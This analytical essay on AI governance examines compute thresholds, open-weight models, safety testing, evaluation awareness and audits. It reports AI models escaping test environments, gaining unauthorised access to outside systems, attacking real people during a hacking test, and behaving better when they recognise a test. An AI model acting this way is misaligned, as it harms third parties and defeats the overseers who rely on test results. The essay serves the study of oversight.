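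When a test cannot finish before a model's release, rewriting the threshold does not help, and someone needs the authority to make the developer wait. People who want governments to be able to stop development are right about this case. It supports a power to delay particular models, but it supports a general halt to training only if intervening after training would be too late, which depends on Barnett's claims about containment.

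The answer depends mainly on whether anyone can predict dangerous abilities before a model has them. Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity (a measure derived from loss). Regulators could test this by having developers predict, before each large training run, how the model will perform on tests of biology, hacking and AI research, and then comparing the predictions with the results. If the predictions proved accurate over several generations of models, legislators could attach safeguards to them in advance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so even scoring the predictions may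 be difficult.

OpenAI's next few models should help show what caused the recent acceleration. If the cause was a backlog of research, progress should slow once the company has used it up. From January 2027, New York's new office will also test delegated rulemaking in practice. Frontier developers now release major models every few months, so the office's first revision of its rules will show whether an agency can keep up.

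## Can rules reach everyone who can build or run a dangerous model?

An agency that keeps its rules up to date still has to identify the companies and individuals they apply to. Their number grows as better methods let more developers train a model with a given ability. It also grows when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and use or modify it without reporting it. New developers are easier to find than people who copy a model, because training takes a lot of chips, which can be traced, while copying takes little more than a large disk.

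### How quickly training gets cheaper

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If progress continued at a constant rate, the computation needed would fall a thousandfold in about 6.3 years at the low estimate and 1.7 years at the high one.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today, which is the American threshold. A tenfold drop in the operations needed would bring it to the EU's threshold. A thousandfold drop would bring it to 10^23 operations, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in about ten weeks. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

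| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with even the low rate of algorithmic progress, this would cut the cost of training a thousandfold in about five years.

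A fixed threshold therefore covers the first model to reach a given ability but misses many later models that match it. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148. The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, which the Commission would have to designate individually.

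Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would have to guess the rate. If they assumed a threefold fall each year and the true fall was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. A lower threshold also brings in more developers. Epoch estimates that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai, released between July 2025 and January 2026, took 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

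### Why the estimates differ so much

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes some later training. For each level of ability, MIRI identified the models that set a new low for the computation needed to reach it, then fitted a line through them. The median line implies that the computation needed falls 16-fold each year. The 60-fold figure is an average with subjective weights, so the top of the range depends partly on how MIRI combined the lines. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

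Trend lines like these are each based on only a few models, so they can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading would treat this as a fivefold gain in one month, which compounds to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, over a year. The difference came from the two companies having different methods at the same time.

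Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation. Researchers usually leave out the computation used to train the teacher, so the weaker model looks remarkably efficient. This is the right way to count when measuring how abilities spread, because a company that is catching up doesn't have to train the teacher. But it can't use distillation to produce an ability that no model has yet.

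Some efficiency gains may also mainly benefit developers with large budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

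This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a minute. If the trend continues at larger scales, a start-up with $500,000 of hardware would get most of the benefit. The trend may not continue, since Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate it over five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower figure, about 1.6-fold a year, when data and model size stay the same. At that rate a thousandfold fall takes almost 15 years. But a real competitor can use better data, so this is closer to a lower bound than a forecast. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A regulator could reasonably plan around the tenfold figure, as long as the plan would still work if the true rate were several times higher.

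### Training across many sites

A developer who cannot build one large data centre may be able to train a model across several small ones, a method called distributed training. This would help the developer hide from officials who look for large buildings with large power supplies, including inspectors under the proposed treaty to limit training. It would not by itself avoid the American or European thresholds, which apply to the total computation wherever it takes place.

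In principle, a hundred sites with sixteen H100s each could perform 10^26 operations in about two years, using chips worth around $50 million. In practice, the sites would lose some of that capacity because their chips have to exchange results over ordinary internet connections. Both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce this loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. He concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the internet providers. Limits on memory or cluster size would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

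### Why nobody can recall published weights

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch the model off because customers used it through the company's servers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights also can't monitor what people do with the model, ban a user, or add a filter when someone discovers a new form of misuse. People can share copies, run them on private machines, and often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Releasing a corrected version does not help much, because anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

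Current laws mostly place duties on the original developer. California's SB 53 applies to whoever trained a model past its compute threshold, and a person who downloads such a model and trains it a little further uses only a tiny fraction of that computation. In Europe, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training computation. This rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but weakening a model's safeguards would normally take far less computation than that.

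A legislature could fix the wording by extending some duties to anyone who modifies a model, and it could make removing certain safeguards a crime. Neither change would help a regulator find out who had downloaded the weights or what they had done with them. Criminal law already forbids hacking hospitals and making biological weapons, whatever tools the criminal uses, and the people enforcing it have the same difficulty finding offenders beforehand. Finding the people who modify models is therefore a structural problem that better wording would not solve.

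Developers can also set conditions in a licence. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under restrictive terms, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Companies that could be sued have a reason to respect a licence, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, who has already accepted a greater legal risk.

### How far open-weight models trail

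Rules on closed models can still gain time if open-weight models take a while to match them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had overtaken it in the 29 days since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

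The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. Barry reports a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

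| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

The gap shows no clear trend. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and a smaller one since, while Epoch found that the gap in general ability widened slightly. Published tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers train with those tests in mind.

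A model that is less capable than the most advanced ones can still be dangerous. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before most users receive it, and attackers can study that code to work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). At that price, far more people can afford an attack that used to require a specialist.

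### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

If nobody can add a safeguard after release, the developer has to build it in beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

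| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

In Moonshot's published tests, the cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they offset only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. These results suggest that a developer cannot easily make a model that is excellent at programming but bad at hacking, since finding a software flaw and repairing it require much of the same knowledge.

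The cuts may also have had less effect because of their timing. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing material at that stage would leave in place whatever K3 had already learned. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look for a test's answers online. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when British and American government testers examined it. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

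Filtering training data from the start may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained small models without text about biological threats. A good deal of later training on the subject failed to give the models this knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Nobody has shown that this works for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

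DeepSeek's higher score also illustrates why one company's restraint does little if a competitor publishes a stronger open-weight model. A criminal can choose whichever model is best for the job. A rule binding every developer would avoid this problem, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and no American or European law can stop them from publishing weights in China.

### Companies that build on open-weight models

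Many ordinary businesses build on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

Models can differ greatly in price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 a task for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

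Regulators can reach businesses like Airbnb quite easily because these businesses have offices, customers and contracts to lose. A government could, for instance, protect its own systems from a flawed or compromised model by forbidding its contractors to use it. But that ban wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model, which is the risk that makes open weights hard to govern.

Rules could more usefully target companies that run open-weight models for other people. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, so most of its users must rent access. A law could require the hosting companies to watch for attacks and ban abusive customers, much as developers of closed models do. The law would not cover people who run models on their own servers, and it would become less effective as small models improved. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able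 to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What rules can still reach

Frontier development is still concentrated among the few organisations that can afford it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026). The most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have always been closed.

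Hardware is even more concentrated. Besides depending on TSMC and ASML, AI chips need high-speed memory that only a few companies make, and most of the chips are in American data centres. But the number in smaller countries is rising quickly, and Barnett points out that a small share of a very large total could still be enough for a secret training run.

Because a few companies lead AI development, rules can usually reach a capability when it first appears. A legislature that can bind a few American companies can require them to test for a dangerous ability, report it and protect the weights from theft. It can't keep applying those duties to every later model with the same ability. Rules could also miss a capability's first appearance if a new method let a small developer overtake the leaders. Nothing in the record so far suggests that this is common, but laws with high thresholds would be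 poorly suited to detecting it.

### How much time this buys

On current evidence, defenders have roughly two to seven months between the public release of a leading closed model and the release of open weights that match it. Within about a year of the closed model's release, a comparable model may run on a good home computer. Software companies can fix many flaws within a few months, but PHP's developers needed about ten weeks to fix theirs, slightly longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models at its release. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran took eight months, so an open-weight model might match the tested one before a similar trial's results came out.

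These lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes available to the public, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If governments required companies to report dangerous abilities in models used only internally, defenders would gain some of those extra weeks or months.

The lags also show that algorithmic progress is not yet the main reason dangerous abilities spread. Even if the computation needed fell 60-fold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would need 1.7 years to come within reach of a small cluster. Open-weight models bring such abilities to small clusters within months because a few well-funded companies train them on large clusters and then give them away. Those companies are easy to identify, and a government can regulate the ones in its own territory before they release the weights, though rules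 cannot reach the copies afterwards.

Governments may decide that restricting releases would sacrifice too many benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and crop diagnosis for East African farmers whose phones have no signal. Defenders against cyberattacks also benefit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

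Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A narrower rule would require developers to test for specified dangers before publishing a model and, if they found any, to withhold the weights or filter the training data. It would leave most open models alone, but it would not cover Chinese releases unless Beijing adopted something similar. An American developer could fairly complain that its users would download the Chinese model Kimi instead.

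Two kinds of evidence would best show how long rules on frontier models can stay effective. The first is a set of private tests for hacking and biology that the same institute runs on every major open and closed release. AISI already does this for hacking, but it cautions that its results don't apply to other abilities. Open models could trail closed ones by six months in hacking but by much less in biology. The second would come from repeating the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues at the scale of a real competitor, around 10^23 operations, with modern data and later training. If a small company at that scale could match a frontier model within two years, governments would soon have to deal with far more developers than today's laws cover. If it needed ten years, controlling releases would matter much more than lowering the threshold.

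## Can outsiders check what developers claim?

Private tests of open and closed models would help regulators only if they showed what the models can do and how they will behave, and the same is true of the safety reports that developers send to officials. How far outsiders can check a report depends on what the developer claims in it.

| Claim | Evidence that would verify it |
|---|---|
| The company followed a process | Records, and interviews with staff |
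| A safeguard works | Determined attempts to break it |
| The model lacks a capability | Tests that would have revealed the capability if the model had it |
| The model will behave well in conditions it has not yet met | Proof that good behaviour in tests carries over to those conditions |

The claims are ordered from easiest to hardest to check, with some exceptions. A company can make an easy claim hard to check by forging its records, and a usually hard claim can be easy to check when a model is weak, because testers can quickly see that it is no use to someone planning a cyberattack.

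### Processes, safeguards and capabilities

A company that followed a process should have records of it, and outsiders can check them for mistakes without any new science. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling files for the testers at METR, and discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nothing suggests that the company had hidden the fourth incident, so outside scrutiny can be useful even when a developer is honest.

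Somebody has to attack a safeguard to check it. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions, which differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, while anyone can use Fable, which has stronger protections against misuse in biology and hacking. The case for releasing Fable to the public therefore depends on those protections. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Customers will notice fewer refusals, but they cannot tell whether the safeguards are still as strong.

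Outside testers can show that a safeguard can fail and measure how much effort it takes to get past it, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it is unbreakable. By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Between one generation of models and the next, however, the time its testers needed to find a general method rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That much work may deter a casual user but probably wouldn't deter a criminal gang.

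It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. A test can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the model's errors of judgement and on a little information from Anthropic.

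Developers face the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon.

Companies also rarely specify which result would change their minds. Anthropic asked teams to do difficult biology projects with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what number would have led to a different one. Unlike Anthropic, he thinks the model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding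 up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Better measurements will not settle this disagreement unless the company says in advance which result would cross the threshold. A law could require that, so this part of the gap is contingent.

### What a clean test record can prove

Nobody can observe how a model will behave in next year's conditions, so testers have to infer it from a sample. Suppose the model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials that resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. They find the limit by solving

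(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
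| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but the trials alone cannot show that. In 2025 OpenAI said that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, three million trials without a failure could not rule out 2,500 failures a day. That number might be acceptable if a failure meant a rude answer, but not if it meant real help with a biological weapon.

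One failure among the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The developer will probably retrain the model to fix the fault, but the retrained model is a different model, so strictly speaking the developer has to restart the trials.

Aviation regulators have long faced this problem. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that in flight would require a thousand aircraft to fly day and night for more than 300 years without such a failure. For flight software, regulators instead check that engineers followed a strict process of tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and testing that code. AI developers cannot copy this process directly, because nobody wrote a model's billions of parameters to meet particular requirements.

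A clean record also means only that the testers noticed no failures. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and cautions that its results are lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

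The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what users will do. If one use in 10,000 involves a situation the testers never thought of, and the model fails in half of those cases, it could pass three million trials and still fail 50,000 times in a billion uses, 50 times the limit calculated from the rule. Running more trials would not reveal the problem if they also left out that situation.

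A company could honestly publish very different incident rates depending on which transcripts it searched. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts (one in 47,000) from tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Its wider search found four in 481 million (one in 120 million). The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which an escape was unlikely.

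Attackers make the problem worse because they search for the rare request that gets past a safeguard and can repeat it once they find it. A safeguard that fails on one request in a million offers little protection against someone who knows which request works.

Testers could respond by making their tests more realistic, but realistic hacking tests can be dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems and people outside the test. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October 2026, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are sensible, but officials may learn less from tests with restricted internet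 access about what an unrestricted attacker could do.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

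Anthropic's system card of November 2026 gives a lower figure because it measures something narrower. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. It found strong evidence of this in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports lower figures for earlier models: 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

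Neither figure shows that the model was hiding bad behaviour. It may have behaved just as well in real use, or the awareness may have changed only a harmless choice. The main complaint from cheema is that the system card gives almost no information about how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that, readers cannot tell how far to discount the company's other results.

Some early evidence about the size of the effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour.

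| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who saw only the runs with the extra line would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement is probably real.

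The same doubt applies to Anthropic's own favorable results. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, according to Pogorelec, so the drop may reflect better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3% despite its lower score for evaluation awareness, which is a modest reason to believe the improvement is real.

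This could severely weaken the assurance that the rule of three provides. Suppose a model passes three million trials but recognises 96% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120,000 trials are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. That limit may be too high, because a model may identify a possible test and still behave as it would in real use. It may also be too low, because the trials that the model fails to recognise may be those that gave it little reason to misbehave.

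Bad test results are more informative than good ones. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that can mistake real people for part of a test is dangerous even if it means no harm.

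Models from different companies share this problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, had risen in Chinese models within months from almost nothing to near the American level. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

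Testers can fall back on monitoring how a model reasons and acts, but this is getting harder too. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor (*Loss of Oversight*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

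Developers also use evidence other than test counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, draws on experience with earlier models and on experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model. It arranges this evidence as a series of claims, much like a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach can justify more confidence than the rule of three would allow, but only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness might be more common.

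### Rice's theorem

Alan McCann (2026) argues that mathematical proof cannot, in general, provide certainty where testing can't, because no procedure can decide for every program whether that program obeys a behavioural rule. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

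No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden message. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that silently runs P and then, if P finishes, prints the message. The checker would find that the new program prints the message exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs for ever.

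McCann is right that a universal checker is impossible, but a regulator only has to assess particular systems, and the theorem leaves at least three ways to do that.

One way to check a developer's claim is to prove it for a single program. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took some 20 person-years. Such work is becoming much faster. Anthropic reports that its newest models wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Regulators could also accept a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse approval whenever it does.

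Testers can also limit the question to programs that always stop. Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but a language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, and a developer can cap the length of its answers. In principle, someone could then check its response to every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a complete check would take far too much computation, a problem that would exist even without Rice's theorem. Researchers can still prove narrower statements, for example that small changes to one input will not change a small model's answer.

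The last option is to restrict what a system can reach. An AI agent on a computer with no network connection cannot attack a website, whatever it tries to do. The regulator then has to verify the barrier, which is much simpler than the model. But barriers sometimes fail. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, after a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. Better engineering can prevent such mistakes, but even a perfect barrier makes a model less useful, because most customers want an agent that can send email and change files.

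Proofs about AI face a more basic problem than Rice's theorem. To prove that a model never helps anyone build a biological weapon, someone would first have to define "help" precisely enough for a computer to check. The same paragraph about growing bacteria might help a student or a terrorist. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and producing proofs faster will not solve the problem.

The theorem does not by itself prove that a structural gap exists, because it applies equally to aircraft software, which regulators have certified for decades.

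### What companies disclose

Much of what outsiders don't know about AI models is ordinary information that developers already have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey about matters such as whistleblowing and internal deployment.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
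|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | D− | F | No |

Companies in the same business differ in how much they disclose, which suggests that commercial secrecy explains only part of why some withhold information. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how it wants them to behave, and it still leads the industry.

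The grades are a rough guide because the experts chose their own weights, and the information-sharing grade also covers a company's lobbying and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company can get a high grade for disclosing a lot, even if nobody has checked what it disclosed.

### What auditors can see

Outside testers see more than the public does, but the developer largely sets the terms. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

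METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. It could check some of Anthropic's claims about the model, but ten days was probably too short to repeat 212 benchmarks. Access has since improved. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to its separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should go much further, with auditors able to examine a model's internals, its training, how the company uses its computing power, and records of how managers made safety decisions. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, as financial auditors often do. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's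 conclusions.

| Level | What auditors do | Obstacle it would remove | Obstacle that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best current practice | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The public has only the company's word | The company can leave out unfavourable information |
| AAL-2, a near-term goal for leading developers | See more non-public information and assess the whole company | Internal deployment and safety decisions are out of view | Auditors still take some of the company's statements on trust |
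| AAL-3, not yet feasible | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of systems and risks | Auditors depend on the company for much of the remaining evidence | A determined company might still deceive them |
| AAL-4, not yet feasible | Verify continuously, in a way that withstands deception | The company might be lying about something important | An honest company may misunderstand its own model |

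AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the *company*, which would be valuable to a government that distrusts a developer, and perhaps to one that distrusts another state. But even an honest company may not know how its model would behave if the model stopped suspecting that it was being tested. Auditors who can see everything the company sees would not know either, unless they had better methods.

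Even the lower levels depend on conditions that do not yet exist. There are too few qualified auditors, and a company that can choose and pay its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also caution that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so each audit should state what conditions would make it invalid. By that standard, the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 is well suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but not what its latest model can do.

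### Secrecy and missing science

Legislators can remove the obstacles caused by secrecy. They could give auditors access to training records, internal test results and the model itself, stop developers from editing auditors' findings, and make companies define their thresholds before they test. Auditors could then check most claims about processes. They could also assess claims about safeguards more easily, because they would know how a safeguard works when they attack it. These changes would cost money and increase the risk that someone leaks a company's secrets.

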